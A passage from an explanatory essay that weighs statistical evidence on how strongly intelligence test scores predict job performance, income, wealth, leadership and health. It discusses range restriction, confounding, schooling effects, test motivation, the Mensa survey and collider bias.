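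The formula comes from splitting the variance in performance into a share that ability predicts, *r*², and a leftover share, 1 − *r*². Among employees, the leftover share stays the same while the predicted share shrinks to *r*²*u*². Suppose that *r* is .5 and that employees have half the applicants' spread in ability, so *u* is also .5. The numerator is .5 × .5 = .25, and the denominator is the square root of 1 − .25 + (.25 × .25) = .8125, or about .90. The correlation among employees is therefore .25 / .90, or about .28. An extra point of ability still brings the same average gain in performance. The correlation falls by almost half only because employees differ less in ability than applicants did.

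Hunter ran this correction in reverse, from employees back to applicants. He assumed that applicants had 1.5 times the employees' spread, which raised .36 to .51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that this was far too much. The firms in these studies had chosen their workers by interviews and other methods, not by the test, and such methods narrow the spread of test scores only to the extent that they correlate with the test. Sackett and his colleagues found no common method that correlated with ability at more than about .50. Even at .50, the people hired have at least 90% of the applicants' spread unless the firm hires fewer than one applicant in ten. Hunter's figure would require a correlation of .80 or more.

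Sackett and colleagues therefore made no correction for range restriction in these studies, added later American and European data, and arrived at .31. They admit that they had used the old corrections in their own research and taught them to their students. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the advice to leave such studies uncorrected. When Sackett and colleagues tried a modest correction and a lower reliability for the ratings, their estimate rose to .36. The correlation also varies with the job, and they estimate that it is above .13, which is still low, in about nine settings out of ten.

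The correlations of .31 and .51 both describe job applicants, so the argument over them matters a good deal to employers. Neither measures how much ability contributes to doing a job, because people who apply to be engineers, for example, have already sorted themselves by ability. If applicants for some profession had 70% of the whole population's spread in ability, a correlation of .31 among them would correspond to about .42 in the population. Nobody can check this directly, because no firm hires engineers at random from the population.

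### Schooling, occupation and income

Studies of whole populations avoid most of this trouble. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) reprints Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many earlier studies. He excluded samples made up only of college students, one firm's employees or members of one occupation. That left 49 data sets on intelligence, all from western countries, in which researchers had tested young people and recorded their success at least three years later. The best of these studies tested people before age 19 and measured their success after age 29.

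The table gives the correlations with success in adult life, corrected for measurement error. The index of parents' status combines their education, occupation and material standard of living.

| Measured in youth | Education | Occupation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence test (best studies) | .56 | .45 | .23 |
| Index of parents' status | .55 | .38 | .18 |
| Parents' income | .39 | .27 | .20 |
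| School grades | .53 | .37 | .09 |

Income is the hardest of the three to predict. A correlation of .23 means that income shares about 5% of its variance with test scores, much less than the one-sixth that the American Psychological Association's panel estimated in 1996. Age explains part of the low figure. Across all the studies Strenze collected, the correlation with income was .01 for people in their early twenties, when many of the most able people are still studying or have just started work. It rose to .27 in the early thirties and .31 in the late thirties, then fell to about .24. A survey of workers in their early twenties will therefore make intelligence look almost irrelevant to pay.

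Herrnstein and Murray claimed in *The Bell Curve* that ability was becoming more important to success over the twentieth century. Strenze's corrected figures, which cover success measured between 1929 and 2003, have no clear trend.

A correlation of .23 between intelligence and income is nearly useless for predicting one person's salary, but nothing else that researchers measure does much better. Strenze also compiled correlations with income from several other meta-analyses, and the highest was .29, for a person's level of education. Intelligence and parents' income were each at .20 when he included all the studies, and personality traits were at about .1. Test scores did not clearly predict income better than family background did. Of 12 samples that measured both, five showed a significant difference, and intelligence was the better predictor in only two of those. For occupation, seven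 of 14 samples showed a significant difference, and intelligence was the better predictor in all seven.

A single overall score also misses some of the abilities that sort people into jobs. *More than general intelligence* reports that occupations differ most in general intelligence, but also in narrower abilities. Among men, sorting by technical ability was about 80% as strong as sorting by general intelligence.

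### Wealth

*Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) used data on 7,403 Americans whom interviewers had followed since 1979 and who were in their forties by 2004. All had taken the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which researchers often use as a measure of intelligence. The correlation between their scores and their later income was .30, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. Zagorsky reports that, with various other factors held constant, each additional IQ point went with $234 to $616 more income a year, so 30 more points would go with about $7,000 to $18,500 more a year.

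However, Zagorsky found no statistically significant relationship between IQ and wealth. Ohio State University reported that even among people with an IQ above 125, 6% had reached the limit on a credit card and 11% had missed payments. Zagorsky suggested that people with high scores save less, but said he could not confirm this with his data.

This is the best evidence in this section that intelligence matters little, and it shows that people with higher incomes don't necessarily build more wealth. But it doesn't quite support the statement that IQ "has really no relationship to your wealth", because it compares people in otherwise similar circumstances, which seem to have included their schooling. Zagorsky also estimated that each additional year of school, beyond a certain point, was associated with more than $2,200 in net worth, and that divorce reduced net worth by more than $28,000 (The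 Wilson Quarterly, 2008). If intelligence helps people stay in school and schooling helps them build wealth, comparing people with equal schooling leaves out that contribution.

The remark about professors' cars is also weak because most professors could have earned more elsewhere but chose academic work instead. Income and wealth measure what people gain from their ability only when they use it to make money.

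### What personality and social skill add

Sweden used to test nearly every man at 18 for military service, so researchers can compare chief executives with other men. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), matched the test results of 1.3 million men with company registers for 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men had run a company in those years. The army had tested each man's reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and measured his height. A psychologist had also interviewed each man, and gave higher ratings to those who were outgoing, persistent and emotionally stable, took initiative and were willing to accept responsibility. Economists call these traits noncognitive ability.

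The median chief executive of a company with at least $1.3 billion in assets scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He scored higher than 92% of men in noncognitive ability and was taller than 74%. Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive, and gave noncognitive ability a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. By their estimates, an extra centimetre of height added about as much to that chance as an extra IQ point.

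The large-company executives were slightly behind doctors, lawyers and engineers in cognitive ability, but ahead of all these groups in noncognitive ability. This is good support for the view that business rewards character and social skill more than cleverness. However, the psychologists also used test results when they rated the recruits, so the two ratings may overlap.

In Finnish data, other traits predict earnings nearly as well as intelligence does. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023, a preliminary draft) compares Finnish conscripts' test results with their earnings between ages 35 and 45. The army's tests included a questionnaire of 218 yes-or-no questions on traits such as self-confidence and the wish to lead. Terviö weighted the answers to predict earnings as well as possible, and did the same with the cognitive tests. The two resulting scores had very similar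 relations to earnings, though they correlated with each other at only .41.

Single personality traits predict much less accurately than a weighted combination of this kind. In the job performance data that Sackett and colleagues reviewed, conscientiousness correlated with performance at .19, extraversion at .10 and emotional stability at .09. Ability and personality hardly correlate, so each adds something to a forecast. If ability and conscientiousness correlate at .10, adding a measure of conscientiousness to an ability test raises the correlation with performance from .31 to about .35.

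Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, correlate with job performance at .42, more strongly than ability tests do. But an interview is a way of assessing people rather than a trait, and a good answer may reflect knowledge of the work, ease with people and ability all at once. Interview results do correlate with ability test scores. Tests of job knowledge, which correlate with performance at .40, are also hard to separate from ability, since people who learn quickly will tend to know more about their jobs.

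Intelligence tests predict some social achievements better than others. Strenze lists a correlation of .25 between intelligence and becoming the leader of a group, and .33 between a leader's intelligence and how much the group produces. The correlation was only .10 for popularity within a group and .07 for success in negotiation. These low correlations fit the case of the unpopular physicist, and they suggest that the tests don't measure most of the abilities a politician depends on.

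Even together, the three traits in the Swedish data leave most of an executive's career unexplained. They account for about 9% of the variation in chief executives' pay. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company executive, and most had other careers, such as engineering or medicine. But 18,000 of them were in management, over 100 times the number of large-company executives. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many managers did not want the top job, and mention connections, experience and luck as other possible explanations.

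### The most successful are seldom the cleverest

In a hypothetical population, ability and success correlate at .3. Both follow the bell curve, and the relation between them is a straight line, so a given increase in ability predicts the same increase in success at every level. The most successful 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in success. The best estimate of their average ability is the correlation times that distance, .3 × 2.67 = 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 112.

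In this imaginary population, greater ability always raises expected success, yet a critic could still find many leaders who are not especially clever. The cleverest person also does less well than one might expect. The highest scorer among 10,000 people will typically be about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean in ability. His expected success is .3 × 3.85, or 1.16 standard deviations above average, which would put him ahead of about 88% of the others but not among the most successful people in the group.

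This happens because success depends on many things besides ability, and reaching the very top usually requires several of them to go well at once. People of extreme ability are rare, so few of them will happen to have the other advantages too. Most people at the top come from the much larger group of fairly high ability. With *r* = .3, about one in 18 of the most successful 1% is also among the cleverest 1%, compared with one in 100 if success and ability were unrelated.

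The Swedish executives fit this arithmetic closely. The median large-company executive earned more than 99.9% of the population, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean on a bell curve. A correlation of .3 predicts an ability 0.93 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 114, which is about what the army's tests measured. Agreement this exact must be partly a coincidence, since .3 is a round number and running a company is only one way to earn a high income. But a modest correlation does lead us to expect scores like these. That the most successful people are not the cleverest therefore follows from the modest correlation, and is not separate evidence against intelligence.

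The same correlation of .3 also implies large differences in people's chances of reaching the top:

| IQ | Chance of being in the most successful 1% |
|---|---|
| 85 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 115 | 1.7% |
| 130 | 3.5% |
| 145 | 6.7% |

Someone with an IQ of 145 is about nine times as likely to reach the top 1% as someone with an IQ of 100, but 93 out of 100 people with an IQ of 145 still don't reach it. A person who knows a few very clever people will therefore mostly see examples of people who didn't reach the top 1%.

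The advantage is smaller in ordinary comparisons. If we pick two people at random from such a population, the chance that the more able one is also the more successful one is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π (in radians), which is 60% when *r* is .3 and 67% when it is .5. An employer making hundreds of hires can benefit from odds of 60 to 40, but someone comparing two acquaintances will hardly notice them.

### Does more ability stop helping at some point?

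Everything above assumes that success rises with intelligence in a straight line. Many people believe that the line flattens, so that a certain amount of intelligence is necessary but more doesn't help. Malcolm Gladwell popularised one version of this view in *Outliers* (2008), with the threshold at an IQ of about 120. If he were right, the last two rows of the table above would be wrong.

The most direct test is to see how people at each level of ability do later in life. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) did this using four long-running British and American studies of more than 48,000 people. They looked at education, work, health and social life, and found no threshold above which higher scores stopped being useful. Where ability was related to an outcome, a straight line usually fit about as well as a curve.

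*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems to contradict this. The study used Swedish records of 59,000 men who had taken the army's test. Ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than they did. Ability also levelled off with occupational prestige, though less clearly. Linköping University (2023) said that differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2023) publicised the study within weeks.

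The two studies address different questions, however. Brown and his co-authors start from ability and look at later success, while Keuschnigg and his co-authors start from wages and look back at ability. A plateau in average ability among top earners does not mean that more ability no longer raises pay. Suppose that every IQ point adds €500 to a man's yearly pay, at all levels, and that one man in a thousand, chosen at random, wins a lottery that pays a million a year. The top 0.1% of earners are then all lottery winners, and their average IQ is 100. A graph of average ability at each level of pay would climb and then drop sharply at the top, although every IQ point still adds €500. When the University of Amsterdam (2023) announced the Swedish study, it suggested that luck probably plays a major role at the top, along with the social environment into which someone was born.

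Although the very highest-paid Swedes were no cleverer than other well-paid Swedes, they were at least as clever as a correlation of .3 would predict. If the relationship were a straight line, that correlation would put the top tenth of earners an average of 0.53 standard deviations above the mean in ability, and the top 1% an average of 0.8. The Swedish plateau is higher than both, at about one standard deviation.

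It isn't clear that the plateau exists outside Sweden. Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish records of 336,000 men, and his results closely match the Swedish ones for the bottom 90% of earners. Near the top, however, the relation between pay and ability became steeper in Finland, whereas in Sweden it flattened. Finnish men in the top 1% of earners had an average score at the 80th percentile of ability, compared with the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Like Brown and his co-authors, Terviö also measured average earnings at each level of ability. He found that earnings rose with ability at every level, and slightly more steeply at the top.

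Terviö calls the difference between the countries a mystery. The Finnish wage data did not include the exact pay of the top 1%, but that should have made the relation between ability and pay look flatter. Both armies reported ability on a nine-point scale whose highest mark covers everyone above an IQ of roughly 126, which could have concealed differences among the ablest men. But Terviö found much the same shape using detailed scores. Among Swedish chief executives, Adams and colleagues found a nearly straight relation between cognitive ability and pay, even when they divided the highest scorers into groups of about 1% of the population each. Chief executives are selected for success, which can distort how traits relate to each other, but the finding gives no support to a threshold at an IQ of 120.

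On this evidence, the threshold claim is probably false for income and schooling within the range that the tests measure well. The Swedish plateau may still be real, but it would describe who gets the very best-paid jobs in one country. All the Nordic studies cover only men.

### Great scientists with ordinary scores

Individual scientists provide a different sort of evidence. Richard Feynman, one of the leading physicists of the twentieth century, reportedly scored about 125 on a school IQ test. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began following some 1,500 gifted Californian children, most of whom had an IQ above 135. His testers turned down William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, while none of the children he accepted won one.

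A single test score is weak evidence of a person's intelligence. In the studies that Strenze used, the scores of people tested twice, about six months apart, correlate at about .83, which implies a typical error of about six IQ points in one sitting. A total score can also hide very uneven abilities, which are more common among able people. A boy with astonishing mathematical ability and a merely good vocabulary could easily score 125.

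But suppose the scores were accurate. About 8% of people have an IQ between 120 and 135, and only about 1% have a higher one. If each person in the higher group were five times as likely to make a great discovery, the lower group would still make eight of every 13 discoveries the two groups made. So we should expect to find physicists with an IQ of 125 even if every additional point helps.

The lack of Nobel laureates in Terman's group is no more surprising. Even if one child in 100,000 won a Nobel Prize in science, which is surely an overestimate, and the children in his group had 50 times the usual chance, a group of 1,500 would produce 0.75 winners on average, and the most likely number would be zero. Patents are common enough to provide a fairer test. Terviö cites a study of Finnish conscripts in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on the spatial reasoning test became inventors,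 compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median.

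## Treating a correlation with intelligence as evidence against it

Some critics accept that test scores correlate with other things in life, and conclude from those correlations that intelligence is less important or less real. We call this reverse inference.

The privilege argument is that tests measure only privilege, because scores correlate with family income or schooling. Orbach and her co-authors came close to this argument when they objected that the word "intelligent" hides the social process behind a student's quickness.

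Other critics point to effort, memory or speed, and conclude that tests measure only that. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, which Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues published in 2011 and have since retracted, reported that how hard people try on an IQ test accounts for part of the link between their scores and their later success. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, a critic of conventional tests, went further. According to Legally Sociable's *The effect of motivation on IQ scores, standardized tests*, he thought the fact that a leading journal found this newsworthy showed "how off-track our society has gone" in believing in standardized tests.

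Another argument is that intelligence comes with something unwelcome and so is not worth much. *High intelligence* (Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues, 2018) reported high rates of anxiety and other illnesses among members of Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2% on an intelligence test. Scientific American soon covered the survey in *Bad News for the Highly Intelligent*. *Clever sillies* (2009), an editorial in the journal *Medical Hypotheses*, similarly claims that people with high IQs lack common sense, especially in dealing with other people.

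### When a correlation is evidence against importance

A correlation is evidence against the importance of intelligence only if it is more likely when intelligence is unimportant than when it is important. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally probable. If the correlation is three times as likely when intelligence is unimportant, they should lower the probability that intelligence matters from one half to one quarter. If the correlation is equally likely either way, they should keep the probability at one half.

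If intelligence mattered a great deal for earning a living, able adults would earn more. Their children would inherit some of the ability or pick it up at home, so children's scores would correlate with family income. Able pupils would also find school easier and stay longer. The correlations behind the privilege argument are therefore what we should expect if intelligence were important. To make the argument work, a critic needs evidence that better fits a rival explanation, in which money raises both scores and success while ability does little.

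By the rules of probability, if finding a correlation makes a claim less likely, failing to find it must make the claim more likely. Yet few critics would accept that intelligence tests would look more important if their scores were unrelated to schooling or income.

### Confounders, mediators and effects

A third variable can correlate with both ability and income for several reasons. Family background may raise both a child's ability and, through money and connections, the child's later income. This would make background a confounder, and ability and income would correlate even if ability had no effect on income. Schooling may instead be a mediator, if ability helps people get through school and their qualifications then get them better-paid jobs. The third variable may also be an effect, as when able people earn more and buy larger houses. The resulting correlation between IQ and house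 size wouldn't show that IQ tests measure only house size.

Researchers often deal with a third measure by holding it fixed, which means comparing people who are equal on it. An invented example shows what this does. Suppose that ability and income correlate at .30, and that family background correlates at .35 with ability and .20 with income. With everything in standard deviations, write each person's income as

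income = *b* × ability + *c* × background + a remainder unrelated to either

The coefficient *b* is the difference in income that goes with one standard deviation of ability among people of equal background. Multiplying the equation by ability and averaging over everyone gives .30 = *b* + .35*c*. Doing the same with background gives .20 = .35*b* + *c*. The solution is

*b* = (.30 − .35 × .20) / (1 − .35²) = .23 / .8775 = .26

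So holding background fixed lowers the figure only from .30 to .26. If we instead hold schooling fixed, and it correlates at .55 with ability and .35 with income, the same calculation gives (.30 − .55 × .35) / (1 − .55²), or about .15, and half of the link seems to have disappeared.

The size of ability's effect depends on the causal role of schooling. If schooling is purely a mediator, ability still has its full effect of .30, about .15 directly and about .15 through schooling. Reporting only the direct effect leaves out part of what intelligence does. If schooling is purely a confounder, because extra years in class raise both scores and pay, the effect of ability is only .15. The correlations are identical in both cases, so we can't use them alone to determine which is right.

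The reverse inference is sound when controlling for a confounder removes the whole correlation, which does happen. *Is Trying Harder Enough?* (Bates, 2025) notes that in surveys, people who know more about finance manage their money somewhat better, with a correlation of about .15, but that large programmes teaching financial literacy often have no effect on behaviour.

By the formula, such a confounder brings *b* to zero only if its correlations with ability and income, multiplied together, equal the correlation between ability and income. In the invented example, a background that correlates at .35 with ability would have to correlate at .86 with income. In Strenze's best studies, income correlated at .18 with an index of parents' status and at .23 with intelligence. Even if status and intelligence correlated perfectly, the product would be only .18, so parents' status as the index measures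 it can't explain the whole correlation. If they correlate at .35, *b* is about .19.

The calculation is rough because Strenze's two figures come from partly different samples. The index also leaves out much of what a home gives a child, such as stability, books or a parent's attention. A critic can reasonably argue that the real confounder is the unmeasured part of family background.

### Comparing brothers and sisters

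One way to deal with the unmeasured part is to compare siblings, who grow up with the same parents and mostly in the same home. If the home explained the link between scores and income, the higher-scoring sibling would earn no more, on average, than the other.

In *A Reanalysis of The Bell Curve* (1995), Sanders Korenman and Christopher Winship compared siblings from the American survey that Herrnstein and Murray had analysed. They found little evidence that unmeasured family background had inflated the book's estimates of how much IQ contributes to adult success. But they found that Herrnstein and Murray had measured parents' status poorly and so underestimated its effect. By Korenman and Winship's estimates, family background as a whole mattered at least as much as IQ. These results refute the claim that IQ scores reflect only privilege, but they don't support the view that privilege is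 unimportant.

Sibling comparisons can err in both directions. One sibling may be healthier or more persistent than the other, and if that raises both test scores and earnings, the comparison overstates the effect of ability. Random error in the tests makes the comparison understate the effect. With the retest correlation of .83 from Strenze's studies, about 17% of the variance in scores is error. If each score has a variance of 1 and siblings' scores correlate at .45, the difference between two siblings' scores has a variance of 2 × (1 − .45) = 1.10. Error contributes 2 × .17 = .34 of that, or 31%. The difference between siblings' scores is therefore less reliable than either score alone, which partly explains a weak result within families.

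### What a year of school adds

The evidence on schooling gives the privilege argument stronger support. People with more schooling have higher scores partly because high scorers stay in school longer. If that were the only reason, we could learn nothing from schooling about where ability comes from. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 142 results from 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people. They used studies designed to separate any effect of schooling itself from the effect of high scorers staying in school longer.

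Some of the studies tested people both before and after they differed in schooling, so researchers could compare those who had started with equal scores. In three large British and American studies, people who completed university scored higher in middle age than non-graduates who had scored equally well in their teens.

Other studies used changes in the law. In the 1960s Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, but municipalities did so at different times. A boy's place and year of birth therefore affected how long he stayed in school, for reasons unrelated to his ability. Researchers could estimate the effect of a year of schooling by dividing the reform's effect on scores at the military draft by its effect on years of schooling. The Norwegian researchers estimated that a year was worth 3.7 points. They would have got that figure if, for example, the reform had kept boys in school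 half a year longer on average and raised their scores by 1.85 points. This method assumes that the reform affected scores only by keeping boys in school longer.

A third set of studies compared children born just before the cutoff date for starting school with those born just after it. The children are almost the same age, but one group has had an extra year of school. In a study of more than 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age did.

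Across all three methods, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob put the gain at roughly 1 to 5 IQ points for each additional year of education. The gains lasted into old age and appeared in every broad kind of ability tested. Some of this is learning what the teacher taught, since 38 of the 86 results from the cutoff studies came from tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic. But the other 48 came from other tests, including tests of reasoning and memory.

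It is wrong to treat an IQ score as a measure of inborn ability untouched by circumstances, because two people with equal potential can end up several points apart if one of them leaves school early. But if schools make people better at reasoning and employers pay for good reasoning, part of the value of schooling comes from the intelligence it produces. To show that the extra points are worthless, the privilege argument would need evidence that they do nothing for the people who gain them. Years of schooling also can't explain why people with equal schooling differ in their scores.

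### Effort on the test

If the people who hardly try on an IQ test also hardly try at work, then effort is a confounder. Lack of effort could cause both a low score and a low salary, with ability contributing nothing. Unlike the objection about memory or speed, this one is a complete alternative explanation of the correlation, and researchers can test it by paying people to try harder.

Duckworth and colleagues pooled 46 samples, totaling 2,008 people, from experiments that randomly chose whom to reward for doing well on an IQ test. Rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or 9.6 IQ points. The University of Pennsylvania's announcement, *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (Penn Today, 2011), put the gain at about four points for people who started above average and almost fifteen for those who started below it.

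One of the pooled studies came from Stephen Breuning, a child psychologist whom a federal investigation had found guilty of fabricating results in other work. The psychologist Russell Warne looked into Breuning's research on intelligence and asked the journal to act, and it retracted the study. *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (Warne, 2025), published on the website of a company that sells IQ tests, reports that the study had supplied almost a quarter of the pooled data. Without it, the average gain falls to 7.1 points. Duckworth and her co-authors then found strong signs of publication bias, which arises when journals print striking results more readily than dull ones. After they adjusted for that, the estimate was 2.4 points and no longer differed significantly from zero. They retracted their paper in May 2025 (Retraction Watch, *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct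 report*, 2025).

Newer experiments have produced about the same result. In 2022 Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac offered money for better scores in three experiments and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points, with no sign that larger payments did more. Bates has since tried to measure the effect of effort itself, using the method of the Norwegian school study. He gave 500 adults a test that required picturing a sheet of paper being folded. A randomly chosen half could then earn £2 by getting at least one more item right on a second version. The offer led people to say they would try harder, but each standard deviation of effort raised scores by an estimated .04 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. A repeat with 1,237 adults produced an estimate of .27, with a margin of error from −.07 to .62.

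Bates concludes that effort does not raise scores. His larger study leaves more doubt than this conclusion suggests, because an effect of .62 would be substantial. His subjects were also adults who had volunteered for paid online studies, so few are likely to have been bored or hostile. The experiments make it improbable that ordinary volunteers differ much in IQ because of effort, but they are weaker evidence about teenagers who don't want to be tested.

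The other half of the retracted paper concerned such teenagers, and its authors say this half needed no correction. Observers watched 15 minutes of video of 251 boys in Pittsburgh taking an IQ test and rated how hard each boy was trying. The researchers then estimated how much of the variance in later outcomes the IQ scores predicted, before and after controlling for the traits behind the boys' effort.

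| Outcome | Predicted by IQ score | After removing effort |
|---|---|---|
| School performance in adolescence | 40.1% | 31.0% |
| Years of education | 15.2% | 11.1% |
| Employment in early adulthood | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Criminal convictions by age 26 | 3.2% | 0.5% |

IQ kept most of its link with education but lost most of its link with jobs and crime. For convictions, the reverse inference is nearly sound in this sample, because the scores predicted little to begin with and traits such as compliance with authority account for most of what they did predict. Duckworth and colleagues noted that intelligence was still a statistically significant predictor of all four outcomes.

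Even these figures may remove too much. A boy who finds the problems easy will probably look keener than one who is failing, so the observers may have been rating ability as well as effort. Bates found a similar problem with people's own reports. In his preliminary study of 393 adults, effort reported after a test correlated with the score at .24, but effort promised beforehand correlated at only .03. People who feel they did well seem to conclude that they tried hard, which makes reported effort an effect of performance. The pattern was less clear in his largest study, where a different questionnaire, completed before the second test, correlated with that test's score at .36. But by then everyone had taken the first version and had some idea of how it had gone.

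### Memory and speed

Most psychologists count memory and speed, unlike effort, among the abilities that make up intelligence or the processes that produce it. If a good working memory helps people reason, then a correlation between memory and IQ is a clue to how intelligence works. The correlation would count against the importance of intelligence only if memory tests alone predicted everything that IQ tests predict, and even then what mattered would be a mental ability.

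Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman (2022) point out in *Process differences as a function of test modifications* that researchers have long disagreed about whether people differ in intelligence mainly because some think faster or because some can solve harder problems given enough time. The survey that Zagorsky used for his study of wealth included a test of coding speed, in which people used a key to match words to four-digit numbers. Scores on this test predicted later earnings even among people with equal scores on the main test. Duckworth and colleagues, following an analysis by the economist Carmit Segal, take this as evidence about effort, since almost anyone who tries can do the task. Someone else could read the same result as evidence about mental speed, so the correlation alone can't establish that the test measures only effort or only speed.

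### Mental illness

Karpinski and colleagues emailed their survey to American Mensa members who had agreed to take part in research, and received 3,715 usable responses. They compared the members' rates of various conditions with national survey figures. According to Big Think's *Why highly intelligent people suffer from more mental and physical disorders*, members were 83% more likely than the public to have an anxiety diagnosis and 182% more likely to have a mood disorder. SENG's *Hyper Brain, Hyper Body* quotes Audrey Kinase Kolb, one of the researchers, as saying that the two groups would have had similar rates if high intelligence were not a risk factor.

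That would be true if Mensa members who answer surveys were typical of people with high IQs. But people choose to join Mensa, and only 20 to 25% of the members who received the email responded. People who feel out of place may be more likely to join, and people with an anxiety disorder may be more interested in a survey about anxiety.

A small sampling bias can produce a large false effect. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people with high IQs have an anxiety disorder, the same 10% rate as in the general public. If 20% of those with the disorder and 10% of the others end up in the survey, it will include 20 people with the disorder and 90 without it. The rate in the survey is then 18%, which is 82% higher than the true rate, even though intelligence has no connection with anxiety in this example.

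Camille Williams and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (2022) by taking both groups from the same study, UK Biobank. People who scored at least two standard deviations above the mean did not have more mental disorders than people with ordinary scores, and they had less general anxiety and less post-traumatic stress. But they had more allergies, as the Mensa members did. UK Biobank's participants are also volunteers, who tend to be healthier than the public, but that affects both groups alike unless illness discourages one more than the other from volunteering. The four long-running studies that Brown and colleagues analysed also linked higher ability in youth to better health later.

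Some of the unwelcome correlations may still be real. Karpinski and colleagues cite earlier research that links high ability to bipolar disorder, and a study of 9,863 people in which genetic variants that raise the risk of autism were associated with slightly higher test scores, even in people without autism. Such risks would matter to the people who have them, but they would not make intelligence unimportant. If high intelligence did cause anxiety, that would be another effect of intelligence, though a harmful one. The bad-bargain argument would still have to weigh that harm against all the other effects. In the Mensa survey itself, about 42% of those who gave their income had at some point earned more than $100,000 a year.

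The claim about social skill has less evidence to support it. Strenze's correlation between intelligence and popularity is close to zero but positive. *Are smart people's personal experiences biased against general intelligence?* suggests that the absent-minded professor is still a familiar figure because clever people mostly meet others whom a school or employer has selected.

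## Why clever people may come to doubt that cleverness matters

The absent-minded professor may be one case of a wider illusion. In the LessWrong post *Are smart people's personal experiences biased against general intelligence?*, tailcalled proposes that clever people mostly know others selected for both intelligence and some other trait they value, such as emotional sensitivity or progressive politics. Among these people, those with more of one trait seem to have less of the other, even if the two go together in the whole population. A clever person who goes by experience will then conclude that intelligence usually comes with a drawback.

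### Taleb and the rare large loss

The essay's example is Taleb, who made enough money trading on rare events that he no longer needed to work. He claims that IQ tests pick out people who are good at academic problems, and that these people do much less well when a few rare events account for most of what anyone gains or loses.

This claim has more merit than its tone suggests. In a market or a war, people have to work out the rules for themselves and one mistake can ruin them, whereas an exam has fixed rules and a wrong answer loses one mark. In Edge's *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, Taleb says that a few unexpected events explain almost everything, and asks how an understanding of the world on 27 June 1914 would have helped anyone guess what came next. Elsewhere he invents two characters, Dr John and Fat Tony, and tells them that a fair coin has just landed heads 99 times in a row.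 Dr John, an engineer, puts the chance of tails on the next throw at one half, which would earn the mark in an exam. Fat Tony, a trader from Brooklyn, says that the coin must be loaded, which is the better guide to placing a bet.

Taleb's point also applies to statistical studies. Suppose a trading method earns $1 million in 99 years out of 100 and loses $200 million in the other. On average it loses about $1 million a year, yet it has a 90% chance of going any given ten years without a loss. If high scorers were drawn to such methods, a ten-year study would probably find that intelligence pays. Adding more traders to the study would hardly help, because the same crash would ruin them all.

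His evidence that clever people do worse in such settings is thinner. In testimony to the US Congress, *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office of Financial Research*, he pointed out that central banks employed thousands of PhDs and still did not see the crisis of 2007–2008 coming. But hardly anyone else saw it coming either, so the failure is good evidence that such crises are hard to predict. It would count against intelligence only if a group of less able people had made better predictions.

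Tailcalled answers Taleb with a study of trading during the dot-com bubble, in which smarter people earned more, were less likely to lose heavily, entered the market earlier and stopped buying once prices peaked. The description fits *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2012), which matched Finnish stock market records with two decades of the army's intelligence tests. Investors with high scores were better at choosing stocks and timing trades, with a variety of other factors held constant. They were also less prone to the disposition effect, which CBS News' *Being smarter means a better investing experience* describes as the habit of selling winners and keeping losers. *Are Smarter People Better Investors?*, on the finance blog Of Dollars And Data, attributes most of their advantage to fewer mistakes and lower fees, and says they timed the market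 better only in certain circumstances.

This is a fair test of Taleb's claim, because the bubble was the kind of event he has in mind, and the high scorers fared better in it. But it was a single event, and the study doesn't show how the same men would fare in a rarer disaster, or whether professionals who design complicated financial products are as careful as Finns managing their own savings. Another reply is that Taleb is a counterexample to his own claim, since he is plainly clever and grew rich from rare, extreme events. He could answer that the tests miss his kind of cleverness, but he would need to provide evidence for that.

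### How two filters create a trade-off

Even if the claim is false, Taleb may have seen plenty of evidence for it. He tends to lose his temper with people who reject his views on long tails and block them on Twitter, while people who share those views have more reason to seek him out. His acquaintances are also likely to be clever, since people generally associate with others of similar intelligence and his subjects attract able readers. He will therefore seldom come across anyone who is neither clever nor alert to rare events.

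Selecting people on two traits together distorts the relation between the traits, an effect called collider bias. The name comes from diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Here the arrows from intelligence and from awareness of rare events collide at "Taleb knows this person".

In tailcalled's simulation, Taleb meets only people whose intelligence and awareness, measured in standard deviations above average, add up to more than 3. Someone with an IQ of 130 therefore needs to be more than one standard deviation above average in awareness, and someone with an IQ of 115 more than two. The simulation starts with a positive correlation between the traits in the whole population, and we can work out the result by assuming a correlation of .3.

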